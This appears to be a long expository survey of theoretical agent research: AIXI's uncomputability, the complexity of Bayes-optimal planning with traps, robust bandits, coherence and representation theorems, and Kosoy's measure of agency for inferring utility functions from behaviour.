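Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is uncomputable for every universal machine. Suppose a program computed AIXI's actions. Then we could write an environment that runs this program alongside the agent, gives reward 0 as long as the agent's actions match the program's, and gives reward 1 forever after the first mismatch. This environment is computable, so it has some positive prior weight w. AIXI follows its own policy and gets 0 at every step. Because it learns to predict the results of its own actions, the reward it expects tends to 0. But the environment assigned probability 1 to every observation so far, so its weight is still at least w, and the expected reward from deviating is at least w. Once the reward AIXI expects from following its policy falls below w, it should deviate, which contradicts the assumption.

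If the environment takes 1,000 bits to describe, w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so this argument alone does not rule out a program that comes very close to AIXI. For some universal machines, a second construction does rule it out, by putting most of the prior's weight on an environment where certain observations encode the number of a computer program. The agent then chooses between an action that gives a reward of ½ forever and one that gives a reward of 1 forever if the program halts and no further reward otherwise. An agent within 1/9 of optimal must always choose correctly, so it would solve the halting problem.

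### Approaching AIXI in the limit

Leike and Hutter think any ideal agent should at least be limit computable, because an ordinary computer cannot approximate anything beyond that. An agent is limit computable if a program's guesses about the right action eventually settle on it.

Exact AIXI may fall short of this because of ties. If two actions have exactly the same value, improving estimates can put first one ahead and then the other (0.52 against 0.51, then 0.503 against 0.504), so the program's answer never settles. An agent that accepts a small loss can avoid this, for example by changing its answer only when another action looks better by a fixed margin, because such changes must eventually stop. The accepted loss can shrink towards 0 as the agent ages.

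Hutter's original value function creates another obstacle because it counts rewards only in histories that never end. Confirming that a hypothesis never stops producing observations would require checking that its program eventually produces one at each of infinitely many steps. With the usual value function and nonnegative rewards, running the programs for longer never lowers the estimated total, so the estimates converge.

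The table gives levels of computability that suffice for an agent with an infinite horizon and discounted rewards. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether any given program halts.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which never stops | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI with the usual value function | Limit computable with a halting oracle | Limit computable |
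| AIXI with the original value function | Limit computable with a stronger oracle | Limit computable with a halting oracle |

### Values for general utility functions

Wyeth and Hutter prove a related result for utility functions that need not be sums of rewards. Suppose that u is continuous and never negative, and that programs can approximate both u and the environment's probabilities from below by printing rising lower bounds that converge to the true values. Then, under the worst-case reading of lost probability (the Choquet integral), a program can also approximate the highest achievable value from below.

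1. If every continuation of a finite history has utility above some number b, a program can eventually confirm it. The lower bounds for each continuation pass b after finitely many steps, and since there are finitely many actions and observations, a single depth of search is enough for all continuations.
2. As the program runs, it confirms more histories and finds more of their probability, so its estimate of the Choquet integral only rises.
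3. Because u is continuous, the guaranteed utility of a history rises to its true utility as the history gets longer. The estimates therefore converge to the right value and not to something lower.
4. To find the value of the best policy, the program works through ever longer parts of all deterministic policies, taking turns between them, and keeps the highest lower bound so far.

In the perilous environment, always choosing action 2 has a worst-case value of 4/3. Looking zero, one, two and three steps ahead gives lower bounds on this value of 1, 1.25, 1.3125 and about 1.328.

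Under the death reading, negative rewards can make this impossible. Suppose only one reward counts, it can be 0 or −1, and the environment delivers −1 if a certain program halts. If the program never halts, no reward arrives, which counts as 0. Lower bounds that rise toward the value would exceed −½ exactly when the program never halts, so computing them would solve the halting problem. Under the worst-case reading, a missing reward counts as −1, so the value is −1 whether or not the program halts.

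The agent cannot choose an action using the theorem alone, because if the lower bounds on two actions' values are 0.4 and 0.3, either action could be better. Wyeth and Hutter also note that near-optimal versions of AIXI need only limit computability, so the stronger property does not directly improve them. It may help to show that AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, converges to AIXI. AIXItl considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps. It takes about t × 2ˡ steps to choose one action, which for l = 100 is roughly 10³⁰ times t.

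### Planning in a reasonable time

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most researchers expect that no NP-hard problem has an efficient algorithm.

Planning is efficient in a single known environment with a small number of visible states. It is harder for an agent with several hypotheses, because the agent cannot see which one is true. For a finite horizon, planning with hidden states is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice and Chatterjee, 2026) proves that the problem remains PSPACE-complete when an adversary picks the environment from a finite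 list. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) studies agents that see the state and are unsure only of the environment, which is drawn once from a prior. In this setting, polynomial memory is enough to approximate the best value if the input probabilities are written in unary, but the computation may still take exponential time.

Kosoy's *Computational Complexity of RL with Traps* shows that coming close to Bayes-optimal performance is NP-hard for a short list of small environments, even if every environment is deterministic. With N hypotheses, an efficient algorithm cannot guarantee an error below about 1/N.

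An example with a row of switches shows where the difficulty comes from. The agent sets each switch once, up or down. Each hypothesis has a condition that lists a few switches and a position for each. The agent meets the condition if it puts at least one of those switches in its listed position. If it meets the condition, it goes to heaven forever, and otherwise it goes to hell forever. With 50 switches, each hypothesis needs only 52 states. If all hypotheses are equally likely, a patient agent's expected utility is almost exactly the share of conditions it meets.

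With two switches, A and B, there might be four conditions: "A up or B up", "A up or B down", "A down or B up" and "A down or B down". Every setting meets exactly three of the four, so the best utility is 0.75. Without the last condition, setting both switches up meets all three, so the best utility is 1. When each condition lists three switches, deciding whether some setting meets them all is 3-SAT, which is NP-hard. Missing one of N conditions lowers utility by 1/N, so an algorithm with an error below 1/N would solve 3-SAT. A theorem that Johan Håstad proved in 1997 implies that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee meeting noticeably more than 7/8 of the conditions, even when some setting meets them all. Random settings meet 7/8 on average.

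If hell lasted only one step and the switches then reset, the problem would be easy. The agent could set the switches to meet the first condition, then the second, and so on until it reached heaven. With 100 hypotheses and 50 switches, this takes about 5,000 steps, which is negligible in a long enough life. The agent doesn't need a setting that suits all hypotheses, because it can learn which one is true and plan for that. This is why posterior sampling approaches Bayes-optimality in polynomial time when the prior is an explicit list of small environments without traps. Kosoy mentions a few larger feasible classes, such as environments whose dynamics are linear in a known set of features.

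Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng described a simple algorithm in 2009 that comes close to the Bayes-optimal policy with high probability after a polynomial number of steps. This does not contradict the hardness result, because the agent may fall into a trap during those steps. Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, study the problem of finding one policy with guaranteed performance in every environment on a list. They prove it NP-hard even for two stochastic environments in which no state ever recurs.

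Checking whether a prior with traps is learnable is also NP-hard. The expanding safety envelope makes this easier. If each hypothesis comes with a list of safe actions, we can efficiently check whether the agent will discover enough of them to find an optimal policy. Kosoy suggests being optimistic about uncertainty that is easy to resolve and pessimistic about uncertainty that is hard to resolve. This is not Bayes-optimal, but it may be a good enough approximation.

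### The search for a rich and tractable prior

A prior over a list of small environments is far too limited for the real world. Twenty objects with ten possible states each have 10²⁰ joint states, and general-purpose methods need time and data that grow with the number of states. Kosoy is looking for a "frugal universal prior" that favours simple hypotheses, covers the kinds of structure found in the world, and lets an agent act almost Bayes-optimally in polynomial time. Each hypothesis typically needs a near-optimal policy that is feasible to compute, since otherwise an agent could not plan even if it knew the hypothesis was true.

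Limiting the running time of AIXI's programs, or giving slow programs less weight as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, typically makes the agent computable but still intractable. A fast program can be very hard to recognise from its output. For example, a short encryption program can stretch a secret 100-bit key into an endless stream of digits that look random. Predicting the stream means finding the key among 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, unless the cipher has a weakness. The switches cause a different problem, because each hypothesis is fast to run and easy to plan for, but planning for all of them together is hard.

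Kosoy suspects that time limits also fit badly with the way programs combine. Two programs may each stay within a limit and exceed it when one calls the other. Kosoy would prefer a language in which the rules for building large hypotheses out of small ones keep planning feasible, and lists several candidates:

- Compositional polytope-MDPs have two building operations. One puts together parts that do not interact, and the other stacks processes that run on different time scales. The optimal policy is computable in time polynomial in the length of the description. Twenty separate ten-state parts need a list of only 200 states.
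- String machines build automata out of diagrams of boxes joined by wires. One version can express any computer program, so the task is to restrict it enough to keep planning feasible.
- Infra-Bayesian logic combines logic with imprecise probability. Its most natural version does not yet have a complete definition, and it is unclear whether it is easier to compute with than ordinary logic.

Deep learning systems may already use something like a frugal universal prior. If so, a good theory of deep learning would be another way to find that prior. Kosoy considers this plausible but gives it lower priority.

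### Learning about computations by running programs

Ordinary Bayesian agents know every consequence of their hypotheses, however long it takes to work out. Kosoy proposes a "metacognitive" agent that has to learn these consequences. Besides acting in the world, it can run programs, observe their outputs and form beliefs about programs it has not run. Someone who has multiplied many pairs of odd numbers may expect the next product to be odd, and this agent could learn about its own planning problem in the same way.

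Running a program seldom does irreversible harm, so the agent can experiment with computations even if its physical environment is full of traps. Suppose its prior covers a small set of environments, some with traps. The agent can compute what the prior predicts after any history, which gives it a simulator. It uses this to look for coarse regularities, such as "these actions never cause a long-term loss", and then finds a good policy given those regularities. If a useful regularity appears only after some real observations, the agent can use it from then on.

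The problem is still NP-hard with simulation. If the conditions on the switches have no pattern, simulation does little more than let the agent try more settings. The hope is that realistic problems have patterns an agent can find.

No agent can learn the truth about all computations, because that would include solving the halting problem. Kosoy would therefore use credal sets, which let a belief cover some facts about programs and leave others open. One way to learn such beliefs comes from research on automata. Efficient algorithms exist for learners that can ask what an automaton does with a given input, and can also propose a complete description of it and receive a counterexample if the description is wrong. The agent can find out what a program does with an input by running it. It may get counterexamples when a plan does worse in simulation than the agent expected from its beliefs about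 computations.

### How hard robust bandits are

In the robust bandit problem, each slot machine, or arm, has an unknown credal set. Kosoy's earlier algorithm for this problem has regret that grows with √T over T rounds, but it has no guarantee on computing time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for a special case with four assumptions, and its regret grows at the same rate, up to logarithmic factors.

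1. The possible arms fill a ball in Euclidean space, and so do the possible outcomes.
2. The reward is a known linear function of the arm and the outcome.
3. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. The arm may shift these equations but may not change the coefficients of the outcome.
4. The solutions of the equations stay clear of merely grazing the ball of outcomes, where a tiny error in the equations could greatly change what the adversary may do.

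The learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arm and average outcome it considers possible. It scores each arm by the lowest reward the arm could bring, with a penalty of size λ added for outcomes outside the ellipsoid, so arms it knows little about get optimistic scores. It plays the arm with the highest score until the average outcome is far enough outside the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. The rounds between one choice and the next form a block, and the number of blocks grows only with the logarithm of T, the total number of rounds. The learner loses about λ in reward per block and another 1/λ or so per round. Setting λ to √T balances the two losses. For a million rounds, the learner loses about 1,000 per block and 1,000 over all the rounds together, ignoring constants.

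Kosoy and Pathak proved a bound of order T^(2/3), mostly by themselves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then used their notes to improve it to √T.

Small changes to the assumptions make the problem hard:

| Arms | Outcomes | Equations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Arm only shifts them | Efficient |
| Simplex | Ball | Arm only shifts them | Efficient |
| Ball | Simplex | Arm only shifts them | NP-hard |
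| Polytope, such as a cube | Ball | Arm only shifts them | NP-hard |
| Ball | Ball | Arm changes the outcome's coefficients | NP-hard |

If the arms form a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or their equivalent in more dimensions), the learner needs only its few corners. An n-dimensional cube has 2ⁿ corners. In the proof for the cube, each coordinate of an arm belongs to a point in a network and lies between −1 and 1. The arm's guaranteed reward rises with the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all connected pairs of points. For three points that are all connected, one best arm is (1, 1, −1), which gives 0 + 4 + 4 = 8. In general, the coordinates of a best arm split the points into two groups with as many connections between them as possible, and finding that split is NP-hard.

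In all three hard cases, even an agent that knows the true hypothesis cannot efficiently find the best arm. Learning must then be hard too, because an agent that knows the hypothesis could use a good learner to plan. It would simulate the adversary for that hypothesis, let the learner play for long enough, and pick the arm the learner played in a random round. If the learner's average regret is small, that arm is probably close to the best.

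An efficient planner is not enough for efficient learning. In another of Kosoy and Pathak's examples, each hypothesis is a hidden group of k points, and the best arm is the group itself, so planning is trivial. But the adversary can show the learner the same network in every round, and that network is consistent with every group of k points that are all connected to each other. To keep its regret low, the learner has to find such a group, which is again an NP-hard problem. Kosoy and Pathak leave open what else a learner would need.

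## What coherence arguments show, and whether behaviour reveals utility

All the agents so far maximise expected utility or its worst case. The usual argument for building them this way is a representation theorem, which proves that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

### What the theorems assume and deliver

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take probabilities as given. If an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy their four axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), some utility function on outcomes represents those preferences. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. If endless hell has utility 0 and endless heaven has utility 1, then ten steps of heaven have utility 0.65 for an agent that is indifferent between them and a 65 per cent chance of endless heaven,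 with endless hell otherwise. Savage derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences.

Both theorems require many preferences that an agent in an unknown environment never gets to express, because it chooses only between policies. In the heaven-and-hell example, each first move brings heaven in only one of the two environments, but Savage also requires the agent to rank an act that brings heaven in both. He even requires it to rank an act that produces the history "left, heaven, left, heaven, …" in environment R, where going left first brings hell.

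Without these impossible acts, we cannot separate the agent's beliefs from its goals. If an agent puts weight 0.4 on L and 0.6 on R and gives heaven a utility of 1, it values left at 0.4 and right at 0.6. An agent with equal weights assigns left and right the same values if it gives heaven a utility of 0.8 on the left and 1.2 on the right. Savage rules out the second description by requiring each consequence to have the same utility in every state, but this requirement only makes sense if every consequence could occur in every state.

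The theorems also leave most of the specification open. They allow dogmatic priors and utility functions that have no best policy, such as the one in the undiscounted button problem. Savage's axioms only require probabilities to add up over finitely many events, so an agent could satisfy them and still give each of infinitely many environments a weight of 0. In 1970 the economist Kenneth Arrow added a condition that rules this out.

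### Rationality axioms for reinforcement learning

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, take rewards as given and derive probabilities, the reverse of von Neumann and Morgenstern's approach. Their decision-maker considers contracts that assign a reward, possibly negative, to each outcome of an event. Sunehag and Hutter call the decision-maker rational if it satisfies four axioms.

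1. Every contract is acceptable, rejectable or both.
2. A contract is acceptable exactly when its opposite, with all the signs reversed, is rejectable.
3. Sums and positive multiples of acceptable contracts are acceptable.
4. A contract that cannot lose is acceptable, and a contract that always loses is not.

One coherence argument proves that there is exactly one set of probabilities under which the decision-maker accepts every contract whose expected reward is positive and rejects every contract whose expected reward is negative.

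With two outcomes, heaven and hell, a contract is a point in the plane. Someone who accepts both (2, −3) and (−3, 2) must also accept their sum, (−1, −1), a certain loss. Axiom 3 implies that the acceptable contracts form a wedge with its tip at zero. Axioms 1 and 2 imply that the wedge and its mirror image cover the whole plane, and axiom 4 stops the wedge from covering the plane by itself. The wedge's edge must therefore be a straight line through zero, and its slope gives the odds. If (3, −2) lies on the line, then 3p = 2(1 − p), so the probability p of heaven is 0.4.

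Bayes' rule follows from contracts that pay nothing unless a certain observation occurs. Sunehag and Hutter include actions by treating the results of each action as a separate event, which gives each action its own probabilities. A policy for a finite number of steps counts as a single choice, so the result also covers sequences of decisions.

The argument depends heavily on the first axiom, which requires the agent to have an opinion on every contract. Sunehag and Hutter point out that someone choosing between two equally good and equally cheap pizza companies only needs to believe that one is more likely to deliver on time, without assigning a probability. An infra-Bayesian agent violates the first axiom. If it believes only that the probability of heaven is between 0.3 and 0.7, it declines both the contract (1, −1) and its opposite, because each has a worst case of −0.4.

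The axioms need an extra condition when there are infinitely many environments. Suppose a contract assigns a bounded reward to each environment on an endless list. The axioms permit a decision-maker that considers only the long-run average of the rewards along the list. It gives each individual environment a weight of 0, so it would accept a contract that assigns −1 to each of the first billion environments and 0 to the rest.

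Sunehag and Hutter exclude this with a condition they call monotonicity. Cut a contract off after environment j by setting all later rewards to 0. For large enough j, the decision about the shortened contract must match the decision about the full one. The average-based decision-maker fails, because it rejects a contract that pays −1 everywhere but accepts every shortened version. A monotone decision-maker has a weight for each environment, with a finite sum, and goes by the weighted total. (Taken literally, the condition is too strong. With weights ½, ¼, ⅛, …, the contract 1, −3, 3, −3, … is worth exactly 0, but its shortened versions are worth ½, −¼, ⅛, …, so the decisions never settle. Exempting contracts worth exactly 0 fixes this.)

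Each policy then corresponds to a contract that pays, in each environment, the total reward the policy earns there. AIXI chooses the policy with the highest weighted total across environments. Under different weights, the same initial choice also maximises the expected fraction of the best achievable reward. If the best achievable totals in two environments are 1 and 0.1, equal weights on totals are equivalent to weights of 10 to 1 on fractions. The two rules lead to different choices only once the agent updates its beliefs.

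Bowling and colleagues note that Sunehag and Hutter returned to the subject in 2015 and contrasted optimistic agents with strict maximisers of expected utility.

### Evidence or proof

Kosoy regards representation theorems as evidence for expected utility rather than proof. When a few natural assumptions lead to a narrow mathematical object, we should be more confident that the object is useful. In Kosoy's view, objecting to a single axiom misses the point, because nobody should expect conclusive proof that a model of rationality is philosophically correct. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy puts more weight on the theories built on expected utility, such as control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning theory. If plausible assumptions lead to a rich, explanatory theory that works in practice, that counts in favour of the assumptions.

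People often object that humans have no utility function, citing experiments in behavioural economics. Kosoy suspects that many of these results do not replicate, and adds that people who learn about their irrational behaviour tend to change it, which suggests it was a mistake rather than a preference. This reasoning is convincing for someone who misjudges the odds of a bet, but less so for someone who hears all the arguments and still cannot rank a career against a friendship.

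Kosoy accepts departures from the standard axioms when a concrete problem requires them, as with infra-Bayesianism. But one can still describe an infra-Bayesian agent as maximising expected utility in a game against Murphy.

Writers on AI safety often make the stronger claim that any agent not maximising expected utility will sometimes choose a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. They conclude that sufficiently advanced AI systems would maximise expected utility, since such systems would avoid dominated strategies. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem supports the initial claim about dominated strategies.

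Dominated strategies do not appear in the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern or of Savage. Dutch book arguments show that someone can exploit an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, but they do not constrain the agent's preferences. The complete class theorem connects undominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

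Thornley concentrates on completeness. An agent may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album. If it were indifferent between them, it would prefer the egg once a dollar was added. If it still has no preference, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, so its preferences are incomplete and no utility function represents them.

The standard argument against such gaps is a money pump, a series of choices that leaves the agent worse off by its own standards. Suppose the agent can take the egg and a dollar, or move on to a choice between the album and the egg alone. It has no preference between the album and either of the other options, so it may move on and then take the egg alone, ending up a dollar short. Thornley replies that the agent's preferences permit this loss but don't force it. The agent can follow a rule: never choose anything worse than an option already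 turned down. Having turned down the egg and the dollar, it would then take the album. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the choices ahead, this rule protects it from every money pump of this kind without ever requiring it to act against a preference. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but he assumes completeness in arguing for the other three.

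Several readers of *There are no coherence theorems* answered that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem obviously is a coherence theorem, since it derives a utility function from intuitive conditions. In the replies on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thornley defended a narrower use of the term by quoting earlier writers who had said that a system either acts like an expected-utility maximiser or wastes resources.

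*Let's look for coherence theorems* turns the stronger claim into a precise conjecture. A player with perfect memory chooses a strategy without knowing some hidden state of the world. The conjecture is that if no other strategy does at least as well in every state and better in at least one, the player's strategy maximises expected utility for some prior and some utility function that agrees with the player's preferences between outcomes. The essay refutes this with a counterexample.

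Preferential gaps make it easy to construct such cases. Suppose in one state the agent chooses between the egg alone and the album with a dollar, and takes the egg. In the other state it chooses between the album alone and the egg with a dollar, and takes the album. Neither choice is worse than its alternative. But a utility function that explained both choices would have to assign the egg at least as much utility as the album with a dollar, and the album at least as much as the egg with a dollar, which is impossible if dollars have any value.

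This agent does lose something if the two states are equally likely. If it made the opposite choice in both, it would have the same chances of getting the egg and the album, and it would also have a dollar. It therefore has a reason to commit in advance. *Why Not Subagents?* discusses a general argument of this kind. One can model an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have a utility function. If the members can make contracts, they will tend to agree on rules that complete the committee's preferences.

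Thornley is right about what the theorems prove, and commitments of this sort push agents towards complete preferences but don't guarantee them. The dispute matters most for predicting what advanced AI systems will be like. Someone who writes down a utility function has already decided that preferences are complete, and Kosoy's main argument for writing one down does not rely on money pumps.

### A utility function for every policy

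Expected utility theory does not say what an agent should want. In Johanna Thoma's account, it only rules out certain combinations of preferences. When the outcomes are whole histories, it does not rule out any behaviour at all. For any deterministic policy π, let mₜ be 1 if the agent's action at step t is the one π prescribes after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. Then define

u_π = (1 − γ) · (m₁ + γm₂ + γ²m₃ + …).

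The policy π gets a utility of 1 in every environment, and any policy that might depart from π gets less, so π is Bayes-optimal for every prior. The utility function is bounded and continuous, and it is computable if π and γ are, so it passes all the earlier checks on utility functions.

An agent might pay a dollar to swap A for B, another to swap B for C, and another to swap C for A, then repeat the cycle. If it cares only about money and what it holds, its preferences are not transitive. But if it values whole histories, it may be maximising a utility function that rewards making exactly these swaps. A money pump therefore reveals a fault only if we have already decided what the agent cares about.

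So we can't predict anything about what a system will do from knowing only that it maximises some utility function over histories. To make a prediction, we have to restrict the function, for example by requiring it to depend only on money or by expecting it to be simple. Assuming that an agent has simple goals and beliefs leads to different predictions from assuming that it has a simple policy. A strong chess player, for instance, has the simple goal of winning, but their moves are hard to describe one by one.

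### Why simplicity alone does not help

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that simplicity may still pick out the wrong goal. In the paper, an observer knows the environment and a person's entire policy, and wants to infer the person's reward function. The person may be irrational, so the observer must also infer a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's behaviour if the planner turns that reward function into the person's policy.

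Every reward function fits an agent's behaviour when paired with some planner, because a planner may ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. Suppose a man smokes at every opportunity. All of the following descriptions fit his behaviour.

| What he values | How he plans |
|---|---|
| Health | Gives in to temptation |
| Doing exactly what he does | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
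| Not doing what he does | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit |

Someone who tried to help him without further assumptions could do great harm. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that for any policy the helper follows, there is some reward function for which that policy's regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

One would hope that the sensible description is also the shortest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is not. Any compatible pair contains enough information to reconstruct the policy, so it cannot be much simpler than the policy itself. The last three descriptions in the table come close to this minimum. If the policy takes 10,000 bits, each of them might take 10,050. The sensible description needs additional bits to separate what the man wants from the ways he fails to get it. Reversing both the reward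 and the planner also gives a pair with the opposite values that is almost as simple as the sensible one. (All this assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language that gives the sensible pair a one-bit name.)

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about people's goals or reasoning that cannot be learned from observation alone. They compare this to David Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about when someone is irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions.

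### Kosoy's measure of agency

Kosoy draws a more optimistic conclusion and thinks behaviour can reveal a utility function if the agent is capable enough. The proposal is a measure of how agentic a policy is. It looks for a goal that is much simpler than the policy, and that no simpler policy achieves equally well. In symbols, the score of a policy π is

g(π) = sup over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ],

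where the minimum is over all policies π′ such that E_M[U | π′] ≥ E_M[U | π].

- U is a computable utility function over infinite histories, with values between 0 and 1.
- M is a universal machine, which determines a Solomonoff prior. U and M together are a guess about the agent's goals and beliefs.
- E_M[U | π] is the expected utility of π if that guess is right.
- K is Kolmogorov complexity, measured on a fixed reference machine.
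- min K(π′) is the length of the shortest policy that does at least as well as π by the standards of U and M. It is large if π achieves something that no short program can.
- K(U, M) is the length of the shortest description of the goal and the prior together. Subtracting it penalises contrived guesses.
- The supremum, or least upper bound, gives the policy credit for the guess that suits it best.

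The contrived function u_π fails this test. Since π does as well as itself, the minimum is at most K(π). But a description of u_π is at least about as long as a description of π, because we can recover π from u_π by finding which action it rewards after each history. If π takes 1,000 bits and u_π takes 1,020, the guess scores at most −20. A constant utility function scores about 0, because the shortest policy maximises it.

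A policy that always repeats the same action is so short that no guess can give it a high score. A policy that reads its actions from a table of a million random bits is long, but it probably doesn't achieve any simple goal better than a short program would. Suppose instead that a chess-playing policy takes a million bits, the rules of chess and a suitable prior take 2,000, and no policy shorter than 900,000 bits plays as well. The chess-playing policy's score is then at least 900,000 − 2,000 = 898,000.

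A computable policy scores at most about K(π), so Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in the policy that contribute to its agency. AIXI's score is infinite, since no program does as well as AIXI. Changing the reference machine changes every score by at most a constant. Kosoy also conjectures that agency is hard to produce by chance. A program that turns coin tosses into a policy can easily produce one with a long description, but if the conjecture holds, the policy's expected score exceeds the program's length by at most a constant.

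Kosoy's measure answers Armstrong and Mindermann by favouring a short goal that the policy achieves unusually well, whereas they look for the shortest pair that reproduces the policy. The guess that the chess player wants to lose scores badly, because many shorter policies would lose at least as well. But the measure also assumes that the agent is competent at getting what it wants, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann said was necessary. The smoker in the table may not meet this assumption.

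*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines another measure by adapting a method for inferring rewards from behaviour. The measure can be applied with respect to a known utility function or a class of them, and the paper gives algorithms for computing it. Kosoy's measure is uncomputable because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity and the Solomonoff prior.

### Simple optimisers with low scores

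A reader of Kosoy's proposal pointed out that a very capable agent can have a short description. For example, a program that approximates AIXI for a goal U by brute-force search can be described by its general search method, the goal, and the search time. The search time can be enormous and still have a short description, such as 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰.

If the search method takes 5,000 bits, the goal takes 100,000 and the number takes 20, the policy takes 105,020 bits. Under the guess that it pursues U, its score is at most 5,020. More complicated goals give even lower scores. A slightly simpler goal might raise the score, but by no more than about 5,000 bits. For a much simpler goal U′, the reader assumes that the same search aimed at U′ would achieve U′ at least as well as the original agent does. That search is about 5,020 bits longer than its goal. So the score stays around 10,000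 or below however long the program searches. The chess player, with its 898,000 bits, is therefore rated far more agentic than a near-perfect optimiser. The assumption about much simpler goals may not hold for every U, but the reader expects exceptions to be strange.

Kosoy agreed that this is important and expects the present version to be only a toy model. A more realistic version would use a measure of complexity that also counts running time, ideally one based on the frugal universal prior. A short program that needs an astronomical number of steps would then no longer count as a simple way to achieve the goal. Nobody has found that prior, so this change has been proposed but not yet made.

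### Can an ideal policy have two utility functions?

To infer an agent's goal, Kosoy fixes the prior and looks for the utility functions that give the policy its highest score, or close to it. A rock has no natural utility function, so the answer for a rock will depend on arbitrary choices such as the reference machine. Hopefully, the answer will depend less on such choices as the score rises.

Kosoy conjectured that an ideal policy determines its utility function up to local rescaling. More exactly, suppose one policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions U₁ and U₂, meaning that it maximises the expected value of each under the same Solomonoff prior. Then for every infinite history h there should be a step n and numbers α > 0 and β such that

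U₁ = α · U₂ + β

on all histories that agree with h for the first n steps. The numbers may differ from one history to another.

Frank_R asked whether even this was too strict, since squaring a utility function between 0 and 1 preserves the order of outcomes. Kosoy answered that squaring changes expected values. A sure 0.5 is better than a coin toss between 0 and 0.9, which is worth 0.45, but after squaring, the coin toss is better because it is worth 0.405 and the sure outcome is worth 0.25. Frank_R also asked about changes to the utility function far from anything the agent does, such as scoring a strange losing position in Go as −1.01 instead of −1.

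This led Kosoy to a counterexample. Let U₂ be the same as U₁ except that it is 0 on every history that contains a certain action the policy never takes. The change can only make that action less attractive, so the policy is still optimal. But after the action U₂ is constant and U₁ usually is not, so no rescaling turns one into the other. Kosoy suggested four possible repairs:

- Let utility depend only on observations.
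- Use strictly instrumental reward functions, whose values an experiment can estimate.
- Compare the utility functions only on histories that the policy can produce.
- Require the policy to be optimal even after actions it would not take.

Another reader found a counterexample showing that the repair based on observations fails. Let k be the number of steps of heaven before the first hell. Let U₁ = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ and U₂ = 1 − 3⁻ᵏ, with both equal to 1 if hell never comes. The prior gives a weight of ¾ to an environment where left always brings heaven and right always brings hell, and the remaining ¼ can be distributed in any way.

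After the agent has gone left k times and got heaven each time, that environment still has a weight of at least ¾, because it predicted everything the agent saw. Under U₁, the expected utility of going left is then below 1 by at most (¾ × ½ + ¼) × 2⁻ᵏ = ⅝ × 2⁻ᵏ, and that of going right is below 1 by at least ¾ × 2⁻ᵏ. Under U₂, these bounds are ½ × 3⁻ᵏ and ¾ × 3⁻ᵏ. Always going left is therefore optimal for both. But near the history of endless heaven, U₁ = α · U₂ + β would require α to equal 1.5ᵏ for every large k, which is impossible because α is constant.

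The two utility functions disagree about some gambles. An agent might have to choose between exactly one step of heaven and a gamble that gives a 60 per cent chance of endless heaven and a 40 per cent chance of no heaven. The single step has utility ½ under U₁ and ⅔ under U₂, so an agent with U₁ would take the gamble and an agent with U₂ would take the single step. The choice would reveal which function the agent had, but it never arises in the dominant environment. Von Neumann and Morgenstern get a unique utility function because they assume a preference between every pair of lotteries, whereas a policy under one prior reveals only the preferences that its choices depend on.

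A repaired conjecture would therefore have to ensure that the agent faces enough different trade-offs. One possibility is to require an infinite score even when the prior is fixed. This would exclude the second counterexample, because "always go left" is a very short policy and so has a small score. The reader who found that counterexample suspected that the problem would remain, but had no concrete example with an uncomputable policy. Another possibility is to require optimality after every possible history. This would exclude the first counterexample but not the second, since the two functions can both be indifferent once hell has appeared. Kosoy also did not know how to extend this requirement to agents with finite scores.

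Agents with finite scores matter because Kosoy hopes to build an AI that infers a person's goals from their policy and pursues them better than the person can. If exact inference is possible only for ideal agents, it doesn't help, because nobody can pursue an ideal agent's goals better than the agent does. For other agents, errors in the inferred goals might cancel out the benefit of pursuing them more effectively. Kosoy suggests giving the AI an advantage large enough to outweigh these errors, for example by letting it run computations that the person cannot.
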